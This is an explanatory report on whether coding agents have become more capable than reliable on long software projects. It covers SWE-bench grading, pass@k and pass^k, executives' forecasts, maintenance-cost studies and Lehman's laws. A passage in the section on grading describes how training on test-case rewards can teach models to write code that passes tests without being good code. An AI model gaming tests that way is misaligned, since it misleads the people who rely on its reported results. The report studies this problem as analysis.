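# Whether coding models have gained capability faster than reliability on long software projects

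## How coding agents are tested, and what a long project asks of them

A coding agent is a language model that works on software in a loop. It reads files, edits code, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again, without a person directing each step. According to Gradient Institute's *The massive change in how software is produced*, most AI help with programming a couple of years ago was autocomplete, which finished the line a programmer had begun. Agents like today's reached the market in 2025. Anthropic released Claude Code in February, and OpenAI released Codex in May. Also in May, GitHub introduced an agent that takes a written assignment and returns a pull request, a proposed code change that a person reviews before it enters the project.

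Coding agents now solve nearly all of the isolated bug-fixing tasks that researchers long used to compare them, and some of the companies that make them describe coding as largely solved. Critics respond that most software work is maintenance, which covers all work on a program after its first version, including fixing, extending and restructuring it and keeping it running. They say agents do much worse at maintenance, where each change has to leave the earlier ones working. How much the two sides actually disagree depends on what the familiar test scores measure.

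A coding agent's score always depends on both the model and its harness, the software that gives the model tools, instructions and memory. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the simple harness that the research organisation uses for its own tests. The model takes one action, sees the output, and takes the next. It can run commands, view and edit files, and apply patches. After every turn, the harness shows the model how much of its text budget remains. It also blocks network access so that the model cannot look up the answer.

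Harnesses have changed scores a great deal. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) cites GPT-4 scores on one set of tasks ranging from 2.7%, with an early harness that only retrieved files for the model to read, to 28.3% with a better one. Simple harnesses have since become good enough for strong models. In July 2025 SWE-bench's developers reported 65% on a set of tasks that is harder to dispute, using a harness of 100 lines of Python, and they now use later versions of it to compare models on equal terms.

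### One task from start to finish

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built SWE-bench, the best-known test of coding agents, from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that maintainers (the people who decide which changes a project accepts) had merged, that resolved a reported issue, and that came with tests. After they checked that the tests ran, 2,294 tasks remained. The average project has 438,000 lines of code, and the average human fix adds or removes 33 lines.

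One of the tasks comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. A user reported that a Sphinx extension formatted the heading "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting was on. The report included code that reproduced the problem and pointed to the lines that probably caused it. The agent gets the text of the report and a copy of the Sphinx repository as it was just before the human fix. It has to produce a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add.

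Grading then runs by machine. The grading program restores the frozen repository, installs the software, adds the tests that accompanied the human fix, applies the agent's patch and runs everything. Two groups of tests decide the result:

- Fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it. They check whether the patch solves the reported problem.
- Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the human fix. They check for a regression, a change that breaks behaviour that worked before it.

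The agent sees neither group of tests. Every test in both groups must pass for the task to count as solved, and a missing test counts as a failure. The median task has 51 tests that check that existing behaviour still works. These come from the test files that the original pull request edited, so they mostly cover code near the change and leave most of the project unchecked.

In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues tested their own model, SWE-Llama, on the Sphinx task. SWE-Llama was given the right file and wrote a single patch without running anything, so it was not yet an agent. It rewrote the correct function, but as though the setting were always on, whereas the human fix checks the setting first. The patch therefore failed a test that generates documentation with the setting off. It looked reasonable and would have fixed the problem for the user who reported it, but it would have given wrong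 results to people with the setting off.

Before the next task from the same project, the evaluation software removes every change the model made, so no later task builds on the model's patch.

Most of the tasks are also small. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025, for Epoch AI) reports that bug fixes make up 87% of SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task selection that became the industry's standard benchmark. Annotators judged that an experienced engineer who knew the project could finish 39% of the tasks in under 15 minutes and another 52% in under an hour. Only three tasks would take more than four hours. These estimates may be too low. When the evaluation group METR timed engineers on four of the tasks rated under 15 minutes, they took between 8 and 84 minutes, though four tasks are far too few to correct the estimates. The edits are small too, averaging five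 changed lines for tasks in the under-15-minute group. In one task from the web framework Django, reproduced in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the whole human fix replaces the end-of-text symbol in two patterns, so that a username can no longer end in a line break.

### From a third to 95%

When Jimenez and colleagues published the original benchmark in October 2023, the best model they tested, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of it. The benchmark was hard partly because some issue reports were too vague to act on and some tests rejected correct answers. OpenAI therefore paid 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers reviewing each one. The 500 tasks that passed the screening became SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Later scores on it come from OpenAI's two accounts and from Anthropic's system card (a technical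 report on a new model) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

| Date | SWE-bench Verified | System | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 33.2% | GPT-4o, in the best of several public harnesses | OpenAI |
| About August 2025 | 74.9% | Best published result | OpenAI |
| February 2026 | 80.9% | Best published result | OpenAI |
| June 2026 | 95.0% | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | 95.5% | Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic |

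The failure rate fell from two in three to about one in twenty in under two years. The rows combine results from different harnesses and laboratory procedures, so small gains between them are weak evidence of progress, but differences in harness could not plausibly explain the whole improvement.

Later figures are scarce because the test has little left to measure. OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026, saying it had been spoiled by flawed tests and by solutions that had leaked into training data. By September the vendor FlowHunt listed it as "saturated at the frontier" in its model comparisons. Developers have moved to harder tests of the same kind, such as SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks need larger edits across several files. Mythos 5 scored 80.3% on it in June. These tests still use a frozen repository and grade a single change once.

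In 2025, when the best scores were well below today's, Brand and Denain wrote that saturation of the benchmark would be strong evidence that models can fix small to medium issues in Python projects on their own. That still seems right, and it is a significant ability. The rest of this comparison covers a different kind of work.

### What a long project adds

A long software project is a codebase that people or agents change many times, with each change building on the earlier ones. It differs from a SWE-bench task in at least three ways, all of which make it harder for the agent.

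In a live project, requirements arrive over time. A SWE-bench task states its whole requirement at the start, and the screening for the Verified set removed reports that left too much open. Brand and Denain point out that this selects for clearly worded issues with an unambiguous solution, unlike what most engineers face day to day. People who ask for a change often don't yet know what they will ask for next month, and a design that suits their first request may make later ones harder to implement.

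The agent also has to work with earlier decisions, some of them its own. Suppose an agent maintaining Sphinx had made SWE-Llama's mistake and no test had caught it. Later features would come to rely on the faulty function, and some users would adjust their documents to its output. A correct repair six months later would have to account for those features and documents, and might itself be a regression for users who had adapted. Gradient Institute lists a related failure among the known habits of coding agents: an early assumption becomes harder to change as later work builds on it, and the agent resists undoing it even when it is wrong.

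SWE-bench cannot register this kind of cost, although its developers noticed the raw material for it. Comparing a handful of model patches with the human ones, Jimenez and colleagues found that the models solved the stated problem with little regard for the style or conventions of the codebase. Many human fixes, by contrast, made structural improvements that "anticipate and solve potential future issues". Both kinds of patch earn the same mark if the tests pass. (The models in that comparison date from 2023, and whether current agents still behave this way is a question for newer evidence.)

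Finally, when work begins on a live project, nobody has yet solved the problem or written tests for the solution. SWE-bench can grade a patch because a human has already done both. On a live project, the agent has only the existing tests, which cover earlier requirements, and the tests it writes itself. If it misreads the request, code based on that misreading will probably pass its own tests.

Researchers noticed this gap in the benchmarks some time ago. In Brodsky's article *AI can write code, but can it beat software engineers?*, Alex Gu of MIT, lead author of a 2025 study of AI and software engineering, said that testing and maintenance are a regular part of real engineering but "rarely reflected in today's benchmarks". The study also stressed that a slight change to one function can affect the rest of a codebase, and that models keep no memory between prompts of how the codebase developed.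 A harness can now partly make up for this missing memory with notes and access to the project's history. The criticism of benchmarks is also dated, since researchers have begun to build tests in which each change starts from the result of the previous one.

### Capability, reliability and repeated tries

In this report, capability means the hardest task that a model can complete at least some of the time. Reliability means how consistently it completes work correctly, without breaking what already worked. A model can be highly capable but unreliable, because it may approach the same task differently on two attempts and succeed only once.

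Two measures make part of the distinction exact. Let an agent try a task *k* times from a fresh start. Its pass@k is the probability that at least one try succeeds, and its pass^k the probability that all of them do. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
- pass^k = pᵏ

If an agent succeeds 90% of the time, the chance that it fails three tries in a row is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, so pass@3 is 99.9%. The chance that it succeeds three times in a row is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, so pass^3 is 72.9%. With ten tries, the same agent scores almost 100% on pass@10 but only about 35% on pass^10.

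The gap between pass@3 and pass^3 is usually narrower on real benchmarks, because tasks differ in difficulty. A second agent might always solve nine tasks in ten and never solve the tenth. It would also average 90% over single tries, but its pass@3 and pass^3 would both be 90%. The single-try average therefore doesn't distinguish the two agents, although the difference matters a lot to anyone who has to rely on them. The second agent's failures are predictable, so a person can learn which tasks not to give it.

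The 95.5% for Mythos 5, which Anthropic averaged over five trials, has this ambiguity. If the same few tasks failed in every trial, the model solved 95.5% of the tasks all five times. If every task had the same small chance of failure, it would have solved only about 79% of them all five times. The true share is presumably somewhere in between, but it can't be calculated from the average alone.

Some newer benchmarks report both coverage and reliability. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) describes a July 2026 revision that runs every model three times on each task and reports pass@3 for coverage and pass^3 for reliability. Its headline score is stricter than SWE-bench's because a solution has to meet code quality standards as well as pass the tests. Three models tied at 34.7% on single tries. Each solved 33 tasks, but they had only 13 of those in common. Claude Fable 5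 led on both pass@3 and pass^3, so at least at the top of this benchmark, higher coverage did not come with lower reliability.

Pass^k still captures only part of reliability on a long project, because it repeats one task from a fresh start, while a project involves different tasks that depend on each other. The arithmetic still roughly applies. Ten changes in a row, each with a 90% chance of being right, will all be right about 35% of the time if nobody catches the mistakes. If the agent has a reliable way to check its attempts, it can discard the failures and try again, which moves its results towards pass@k. Without such a check, the failures stay in the codebase and the next change builds on them.

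### What "outpaced" can mean

The claim that capability has outpaced reliability has at least three readings, which call for different evidence.

The claim that capability has grown faster than reliability could mean that coding agents are less reliable than their test scores suggest. An agent that solves 95% of isolated tasks may get a much smaller share of changes right in a real project, or may damage the code in ways the tests miss. This reading describes agents at a single point in time, so comparing the same model's results on isolated tasks and on long projects would give direct evidence for or against it.

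Another reading is that reliability is rising, but more slowly than capability. Testing this requires measurements from at least two dates, and the answer can depend on the choice of scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over a year an agent's score on isolated tasks rises from 80% to 95%, while the share of long maintenance runs it completes without a regression rises from 30% to 60%. Reliability has risen twice as fast in percentage points. But it has lagged in the proportion of failures eliminated, because the agent eliminated three quarters of its failures on isolated tasks and fewer than half of those on long runs.

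The claim can also mean that agents are not reliable enough to work unsupervised. Whether this is true depends on the work as much as on the agent. One bad change in twenty is tolerable in a throwaway prototype or in a product where a competent reviewer reads every change, but disastrous in a payroll system that nobody reviews.

A person can accept one of these claims and reject another. An engineering manager might agree that agents are not fit to run the payroll system alone but deny that the test scores are misleading, because nobody on the team took a bug-fixing score to mean that an agent could run payroll. In the invented example above, a researcher who measures the gap in percentage points would say that reliability is far below the test scores but catching up.

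## The case that coding is largely solved

In February 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and runs it at Anthropic, said on Lenny's Podcast that coding was now "largely solved", at least for work like his own (*Head of Claude Code*, 2026). Claude Code had written all of his code since the previous November, and he was submitting 10 to 30 pull requests a day. He expected the same to become increasingly true of "every kind of codebase, every tech stack" over the next few months.

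Cherny has since complained that people quote the slogan without its qualifier. In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, an interviewer put the critics' case to him in May, and he called it "totally right". He explained that he works on small, fairly new codebases, while large customers such as NASA have big, complicated ones where "the model still makes mistakes, and its code isn't always perfect". He also qualifies the claim in Station F's *Boris Cherny, Anthropic*, where he describes the problem as essentially solved for code that resembles what models saw in training, such as programs built with the common web tools React and TypeScript.

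With its qualifiers restored, the claim covers only code that is new, small and conventional. This is a large concession to the critics, since many long projects are none of these. But Cherny also thinks the range of code it covers is growing quickly. By August he considered programming close to solved for most development tasks, according to Huxiu's *Claude Code创始人Boris Cherny：Opus 5可连续运行数周，编程正在被解决* (2026), a Chinese account of one of his talks.

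His own work explains some of this confidence. Claude Code wrote perhaps 20% of his code in February 2025, 30% in May and all of it in November. In May 2025 he predicted that by the end of the year programmers might no longer need an IDE, the editing program in which they traditionally write code, and this came true at least for him.

### Who checks the result

Even in February, Cherny did not think people could be "totally hands-off", and he still looked at the code himself. At Anthropic, Claude reviewed every pull request and then a human did, except for prototypes that would never be put to real use.

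By June the human part had apparently shrunk. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’*, describes a team of Claude instances, each with a different role, that review pull requests together, leaving a human to approve the change. Cherny said the team catches "pretty much every bug", and Lichtenberg remarked on how much that claim depends on "pretty much". The objection is fair, because at dozens of pull requests a day per engineer, even a small share of missed bugs adds up, and Cherny didn't specify how small the share is.

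### Amodei's 90% forecast

On 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. He said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it writes essentially all of it (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

Amodei did not say whose code he meant. For the industry as a whole, the forecast was wrong. Fortune (2026) reported in January that AI wrote about 20% to 40% of the code in most businesses other than Anthropic. A more charitable reading limits the forecast to Anthropic. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, checked that version about seven months after the forecast in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* It estimated that AI wrote nearer 50% of the lines that Anthropic merged, with a minority of teams at around 90%. The overall figure came closer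 to 90% only when throwaway scripts were included. Amodei had meanwhile called the forecast "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then said under questioning that it held for many teams but "not uniformly".

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's later figure that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, eight months after the forecast's latest date. Anthropic would presumably have said so if the share had passed 90%, so the forecast was too early even for Anthropic. But it was right about the direction, and the share rose very fast from low single digits in February 2025.

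Elsewhere the share is lower and less certain. In April 2026 Google put it at 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*). *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) gives a figure of 47%, from a survey of developers by the toolmaker JetBrains. These figures count different things, and nobody has measured the whole industry. As of December 2026, AI probably writes nearly all the code in some teams and perhaps half of it more widely. Amodei thought AI could be writing "essentially all" code by March 2026, which is true of Claude Code and some other products but not of Anthropic as a whole.

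### From coding to software engineering

Amodei himself doesn't put much weight on the 90% figure. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that it was "a very weak criterion" and that people had wrongly heard it as a forecast about jobs. He set out a scale of increasingly strong claims:

- Models write 90% of the lines of code.
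- Models write all of them.
- Models do 90% of software engineers' tasks from end to end, including setting up systems, testing features and writing memos.
- Models do all of today's tasks.
- Demand for software engineers falls by 90%.

The gap between the first two steps and the rest is large. Cherny estimates that he used to spend about half his day typing code and the other half talking to users, planning, debugging and working out how things behaved. "Coding is solved" was never meant to cover that second half. Output figures can hide the difference. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before, and warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Redwood Research guessed that AI writing 90% of the code would less than double an engineer's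 productivity, because AI also makes it easy to write code of very little value.

Both men have nevertheless made forecasts about the whole job. At Davos on 20 January 2026, Amodei said that "we might be six to twelve months away" from models doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do end to end. *'We're 6-12 Months Away From AI Doing Everything Software Engineers Do'* (Rahul M, 2026) includes Amodei's hedges, among them "I think" and "I don't know", but its headline omits them. Three weeks later Amodei gave Patel a longer estimate of one or two years for end-to-end coding. According to Station F, Cherny expected software engineering, including debugging, code review and operations, to be largely automated by the end of 2026.

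The Davos forecast runs until 20 January 2027, about six weeks from now. "Most" may already be true of some small teams working on new products, but "all" looks very unlikely by then, as does Cherny's year-end prediction if it applies to the whole industry. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that agents started just over 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September, up from 17% in March. That is fast growth, but agents still did not start most of the changes, and starting a change is only one part of an engineer's work.

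Anthropic is also still hiring developers. Asked why, Cherny replied that someone has to prompt the models, talk to customers, coordinate with other teams and decide what to build. Willison quotes him as saying that "great engineers are more important than ever."

### Engineers and testers outside Anthropic

Other engineers describe the same change in their working day. StaffEng's *I Haven't Opened an IDE Since November* takes its title from Will Maier of the payments company Stripe. Spotify announced in February 2026 that its best developers had not written a line of code since December. When Cherny asked a couple of hundred founders at the startup programme Y Combinator whether Claude Code wrote all of their code, half raised their hands. Only one said a model wrote none of it.

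These reports are good evidence that skilled people can now build software without writing the code themselves. They are weaker evidence about reliability, because an engineer who writes no code may still spend the day specifying, checking and rejecting it. Amodei's own example is ambiguous in this way. At Davos, he described Anthropic engineers who let the model write the code and then "edit it", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Coding Profession Could Disappear Within a Year*.

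Latent Space, a publication for people who build with AI, made a stronger claim after early testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in late 2026. It called the model one of a new class that are "fully capable AI Engineers in their own right". Its writers ran more than 20 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) through the model. They built a dozen tools for themselves, four of which replaced software they had been paying for. They also built an "incomplete but functional" substitute for GitHub and the hosting service Vercel. One main agent often managed 20 to 50 others, watching their runs, fixing the faults it found and starting again.

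The job of "AI engineer" is narrower than it may sound. The writers list choosing and training models, labelling data, keeping data pipelines busy, and deploying and debugging systems. The work took about a month and was mostly new and mostly for their own use. It supports the claim that Astra can build working systems with little help, but a month is too short to find out how well those systems would work after a year of changes.

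Several of these speakers have a commercial interest. Anthropic sells Claude Code and was planning to go public in 2026 (Munis, 2026, *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’*), and OpenAI gave Latent Space early access and generous usage limits. This is a reason to trust their dated figures more than their descriptive language, and to give more weight to admissions that don't help sales, such as Cherny's about large customers' codebases.

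### The argument, premise by premise

None of these speakers sets out the whole case in steps. Assembled from what they say, it runs roughly like this:

1. Given a clear specification, an agent can now write the code cheaply and will usually get it right.
2. A longer project is a sequence of such pieces.
3. Models can test their own output and repair what fails.
4. Each generation of models succeeds at longer work than the one before.

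If all four hold, whatever agents still get wrong is a remainder that better checking and newer models will shrink.

Near-perfect scores on isolated tasks support the claim that agents can implement a clear specification, and so does the price. Latent Space paid about $100 for two days of work for which it would expect to pay a junior engineer $200 to $1,000 a day. Results are more mixed when the specification is loose. In June 2026 Anthropic reported a 76% success rate on complex, open-ended coding tasks, according to DrMBL's *Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Own Code*. The rate had risen by 50 percentage points in six months, but about one task in four remained unsolved. According to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*, Anthropic also judged Claude's code "roughly at parity" with its engineers' own, having rated it somewhat worse in late 2025.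 The dispute is over whether code that passes its tests is also code that a maintainer would want to keep.

Treating a project as a sequence of pieces is partly an empirical claim and partly a choice about how to describe the work. Engineers divide projects up, and agents now do too. Cherny's favourite example is the rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, in days instead of the year he says a human team would have needed. But somebody has to decide where one piece ends and the next begins. In March 2025 Amodei listed what a programmer would still have to supply, including the overall design, the fit with other people's code and the common sense to spot an insecure design. He called these "little islands" and expected AI to handle them eventually. Critics dispute that the pieces are independent enough to describe a project this way, so the question becomes whether errors and bad structure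 build up across them.

An agent's reliability on a long project depends mostly on how well it checks its own work. As a hypothetical example, suppose a project needs 100 pieces and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. Without checking, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If the agent catches and repairs 90% of the faulty pieces, the error rate per piece falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the chance that all 100 are right rises to about 61%. If it catches and repairs 99%, the chance rises to about 95%.

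The evidence on how well checks work in practice includes Cherny's account of a memory leak, a fault that makes a program use more and more memory until it crashes. He was looking for the cause by hand when a newer colleague asked Claude to find it. Claude recorded what was in memory, wrote a small tool to analyse the recording, found the fault and submitted a fix before Cherny could. Anthropic also runs 20 to 30 automated maintenance routines every day to remove dead code, add missing tests and merge duplicated structures. If the routines work well, that would address the critics' concern directly, because agents would be fixing the problems that agents create. The checks may still miss a misread request, because it gives no warning, unlike a crash, and a reviewing model may make the same mistake.

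The claim about longer work has the most striking numbers behind it. Cherny says that in late 2024 Claude Code could run for perhaps 30 seconds before it went wrong. In May 2026 he had hundreds of agents, sometimes thousands, running for 5 to 20 hours every night, and by August Opus 5 had spent more than two weeks on a single rewrite. These figures measure only running time, though, and an agent can run for two weeks and produce something that nobody should merge. The argument depends on how much of the long work is correct, and whether that share is rising as fast as the running times.

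Amodei forecasts that the documented trend will continue, mainly because coding can be verified, meaning that a computer can check whether an answer is right and training can reward the model accordingly. He is slightly less sure about work that can't be checked this way, such as writing a novel, although he says models already carry over much of what they learn from one kind of work to the other. Long projects contain both kinds. A computer can check today whether a program passes its tests, but it is much harder to check whether the code will be easy to change next year, so that part of the case depends on the carry-over Amodei expects.

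## The case that capability has outrun reliability

The engineer Marc Brooker put the critics' case briefly in April 2026, writing in *It's time to be right* that the opportunity for AI agents will be "more limited by defect rate than capabilities". He also called the previous five months the most exciting of his nearly 30 years building software, so he isn't hostile to AI. In *Coding is NOT solved*, Ewerlöf (2026) makes the case at greater length and more angrily, though he too is an early adopter and has built his own harness.

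Critics argue that much of the cost of software comes after its first version, when mistakes and clumsy designs cause problems that tests on isolated tasks never measure. Because developers train models, and customers choose them, largely on results a computer can grade, these critics say test scores can rise while the code gets no easier to maintain.

Ewerlöf also says coding will be one of the last areas that the current generation of language models takes over. That claim is hard to reconcile with a 95% success rate on small fixes, but the argument about maintenance doesn't depend on it.

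### How much of the cost comes later

Ewerlöf says that creating software has become much cheaper, but that maintenance, reliability, security and scalability make up most of the cost. He gives no figure, but people usually quote maintenance as 60% to 80% of a program's lifetime cost. Wood's *The 60/60 Rule* puts the average at 60% and the range at 40% to 80%, without naming a source. Koskinen's *Software Maintenance Costs* (2015) lists eight figures published between 1979 and 2000, running from "more than 50%" to "more than 90%". These figures are shares of different things, including staff time, total software costs and whole information systems budgets.

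The range dates back to the late 1970s and early 1980s. *Characteristics of application software maintenance*, a 1978 paper by Lientz, Swanson and Tompkins, gives the top of it. The paper mentions "rough estimates" as high as 75% to 80% before presenting its own survey, which 69 organisations answered.

The lower part of the range is similar to the share that US federal managers estimated, which the National Bureau of Standards' *Guidance on Software Maintenance* (1983) gives as 60% to 70%. The Bureau cited a report by GAO, the government's auditor. *Federal Agencies' Maintenance Of Computer Programs* (1981) found that two-thirds of the programmers at 15 federal sites worked on maintenance, and that maintenance took over half of programmers' time at 409 sites that returned questionnaires. It also found that managers generally had no cost accounting data on maintenance, which makes their estimates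 hard to trust. *Estimating Software Maintenance* (Mukhija, 2003) reproduces Barry Boehm's 1981 compilation of ten-year figures for large organisations, which come closer to lifetime cost and start at 60%.

The best-known survey, for which Lientz and Swanson questioned 487 organisations from late 1977, gives a lower figure. EDP Analyzer's *Easing the Software Maintenance Burden* (1981) reports that maintenance took an average of 45% of their systems and programming resources. DZone's *Lientz and Swanson on Software Maintenance* reports half of staff time. Its writer bought the original book after finding four conflicting versions of the results.

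Maintenance's share of a company's staff time also differs from its share of a program's lifetime cost, because surviving programs keep needing work while those scrapped early no longer take up staff time. Derek Jones corrected for this in *Average maintenance/development cost ratio is less than one* (Shape of Code, 2017), using data on IBM mainframe software. He put the average ratio of maintenance to development cost at about 0.81, which makes maintenance roughly 45% of the total. Yet at any given moment, about 79% of the applications under maintenance would have cost more to maintain than to build.

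So the familiar estimate that maintenance makes up 60% to 80% of software costs rests mostly on evidence more than 40 years old, and "about half" is easier to defend. The critics' argument still holds if the share is half. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program costs 50 to build and 50 to maintain. If agents cut the building cost by 90% and don't change the maintenance cost, maintenance becomes 50 out of 55, or 91% of the total. But Jones's data also support the view that most software isn't used long enough to repay much investment in making it maintainable, which is less convenient for the critics.

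Maintenance involves more than fixing errors. In the survey of 487 organisations, enhancements for customers took 41.8% of maintenance effort and fixing errors took 21.7%. SWE-bench tasks are mostly bug fixes in mature projects, so the high scores already show that agents can do a single piece of maintenance. The critics' case therefore also depends on the claim that a series of such changes does damage that the scores don't measure.

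### Lehman's laws

Meir Lehman and Laszlo Belady described such damage long before coding agents existed. They began to formulate their laws of software evolution in 1974, and the list eventually grew to eight. The laws cover what Lehman called E-type programs, which serve some activity in the world, such as running a payroll, and have to keep up as that activity changes. He contrasted them with S-type programs, which only have to meet an exact specification, as a program that solves a chess puzzle does. Four of the laws bear most directly on agents:

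- **Continuing change.** People must keep adapting the program, or it becomes less and less satisfactory.
- **Increasing complexity.** The program grows more complex as it changes, unless someone works to hold the complexity down.
- **Declining quality.** Quality appears to fall unless people maintain the program rigorously and adapt it to its surroundings.
- **Conservation of familiarity.** The people who develop and use the program have to keep their mastery of it, and growing too fast erodes that mastery.

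A SWE-bench task treats a piece of an E-type program as though it were S-type, because the tests serve as an exact specification. In a 1980 passage quoted in *Meir Lehman on maintainability and software development lifecycle*, Lehman wrote that the cost of each change must start as low as possible and grow as little as possible as the system ages, but SWE-bench can't measure that growth.

But Lehman's law of increasing complexity described programs that people wrote. In 1983 the National Bureau of Standards complained that an "endless succession" of quick fixes had made some well-designed government programs impossible to maintain. Measured decay in agents' code therefore supports the critics only if people making the same changes would have done less harm. The law also applies only when no one works to reduce the complexity. Agents can do that work too, and it is the purpose of Anthropic's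 automated maintenance routines.

The critics have a better case on familiarity with the code. AAIF's *Code is cheap proof is the bottleneck* describes a team that produced 3,478 pull requests in ten months and merged 2,822. Its principal engineer, Austin Brown, worries about "comprehension debt", where an engineer can ship in two hours what once took two days but doesn't understand it well enough to debug it in the middle of the night. Agents may need less familiarity than people do because they can reread the code every time, but the person who has to step in when the agent fails still needs it.

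### What gets graded

Gu, Jain and colleagues (2025) give the fullest explanation of why models would improve at passing tests but not at writing code that lasts. In *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering*, they wrote that users' experience had not kept up with the rapid gains on SWE-bench. They attributed this partly to qualities that automated tests can't cleanly describe, such as good interface design and clean, idiomatic code.

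One of their examples comes from Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. A user asked for support for a new file format. Developers who add a format normally write code both to read it and to write it, but the request didn't spell this out. The models in the example implemented only the reading half.

The authors also pointed to training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. If the reward comes from test cases, code that passes often gets the same reward whether it is good or bad. They cited an earlier finding that models tended to duplicate a project's existing code when they could have called it, which leaves maintainers with several copies to keep consistent.

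This is a plausible account of how test scores could rise without maintainability improving, but it assumes that ungraded qualities don't improve, which is a hypothesis. The paper dates from March 2025, describes the models of that time, and doesn't track maintainability across successive models. Skill at graded work may carry over to ungraded work, as Amodei expects. Training on longer tasks could also reward good structure indirectly, because an agent that writes messy code early will have more trouble passing the tests at the end. If Anthropic is right that Claude's code has roughly caught up with its engineers' own, that also counts against the hypothesis.

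What people grade also changes. Senior SWE-Bench already requires acceptable code quality for its headline score, and other researchers have lengthened the tasks. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 very long tasks, with attempts averaging 27.2 million tokens. The best agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks. This confirms that scores on short tasks are a poor guide to performance on very long ones, but it doesn't show whether the agents were unreliable at work they could sometimes do or couldn't do most of it.

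A more recent result fits the critics' account of training. When an interface inside the Linux kernel changes, maintainers have to make matching changes in many device drivers, which they can do in bulk with a tool called Coccinelle. Shape of Code's *Coding agents as developer tool or tool front end?* (2026) reports a study that compared Coccinelle with agents using three models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The agents "did not perform very well". Jones guesses that this is because such jobs are rare in training data. In any case, he thinks it would make more sense for an agent to operate Coccinelle.

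### From 90% to 99%

Gorman (2026), in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, argues that people underestimate how much work remains when a system is 90% reliable. Reaching 99% means cutting errors tenfold, from ten in a hundred to one in a hundred. Gorman says this step is as hard as reaching 90% was, and that going from 99% to 99.9% is just as hard again. He bases this on experience with high-integrity software and offers no data on agents. He also sells training in the practices he recommends.

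His rule is less pessimistic than the "wall" in his title. If a developer took two years to reach 90%, the rule predicts another two years to reach 99% and two more to reach 99.9%. Anyone who expected to finish in a few months would be badly wrong, but errors would still fall tenfold every two years. That pace has a precedent on isolated tasks, since the failure rate on SWE-bench Verified fell about thirteenfold between August 2024 and June 2026, but this doesn't show whether the pace holds on long projects.

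Gorman expects less from the models themselves. Gorman's *Agentic Horizons* asserts that physics makes them unlikely to get much more reliable, which the recent scores count against. He therefore puts the emphasis on checking, and gives a formula for the reliability of a single step:

R = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − P)

Here C is the probability that the model gets the step right, and P is the probability that a check catches the error if it doesn't. The earlier example of a 100-piece project used this arithmetic, and its outcome depended mostly on P. Gorman adds that even an R of 99.9% doesn't guarantee an error-free result over a long job.

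Gorman also says that 99.9% is far better than most development teams have ever managed, which weakens his case. If most teams have worked below that level, long projects can survive many errors, and the fair standard for an agent is an ordinary team with its usual checks.

The remaining argument is about effort. Gorman takes from the software writer Steve McConnell the idea that catching more bugs before release saves effort up to a point, after which the effort rises steeply. He suspects that autonomous coding has a similar optimum, with a person still closely involved. He may be right for now, but the optimum will move if agents also make checking less work.

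### Who answers for the code

Ewerlöf accepts that reading the code isn't strictly necessary for personal software, prototypes that test an idea, throwaway automation whose results a person can check, or cyberattacks, where the attacker deliberately puts the risk on someone else. But in healthcare, finance, aviation and similar fields, a mistake can lead to deaths, financial losses or lawsuits. He says how closely people should study the code depends on how many users a failure would affect, whether it would spread, and how soon anyone would notice. A lower error rate would also change how closely they need to study it.

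He also makes an argument about accountability. Nobody can fine or imprison an AI system, so a person has to answer for what it does, and he holds that people can't be responsible for what they don't understand. Even an agent that never made a mistake would be impossible to punish, so reliability scores can't settle this part of the dispute, even if they show that agents are improving.

The premise about understanding is open to challenge, though. Executives already answer for systems whose code they have never read, relying on engineers, tests and audits. Ewerlöf might reply that an engineer under the executive does understand the system. Part of his worry can be tested with outage records, which should show whether people who haven't read the code take longer to repair it after an agent fails.

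### What an agent cannot find in the code

Mastykarz (2026), a developer advocate at Microsoft, makes a milder case in *"Coding is solved" misses the point*. He concedes that turning a clear specification into working software is close to solved, but he is concerned about how a company arrives at the specification. Before adding even a button, someone in an established organisation has to find out which service owns the function, whether suitable code already exists, what security rules apply and which other systems the change would affect. It also helps to know why nobody added the button before.

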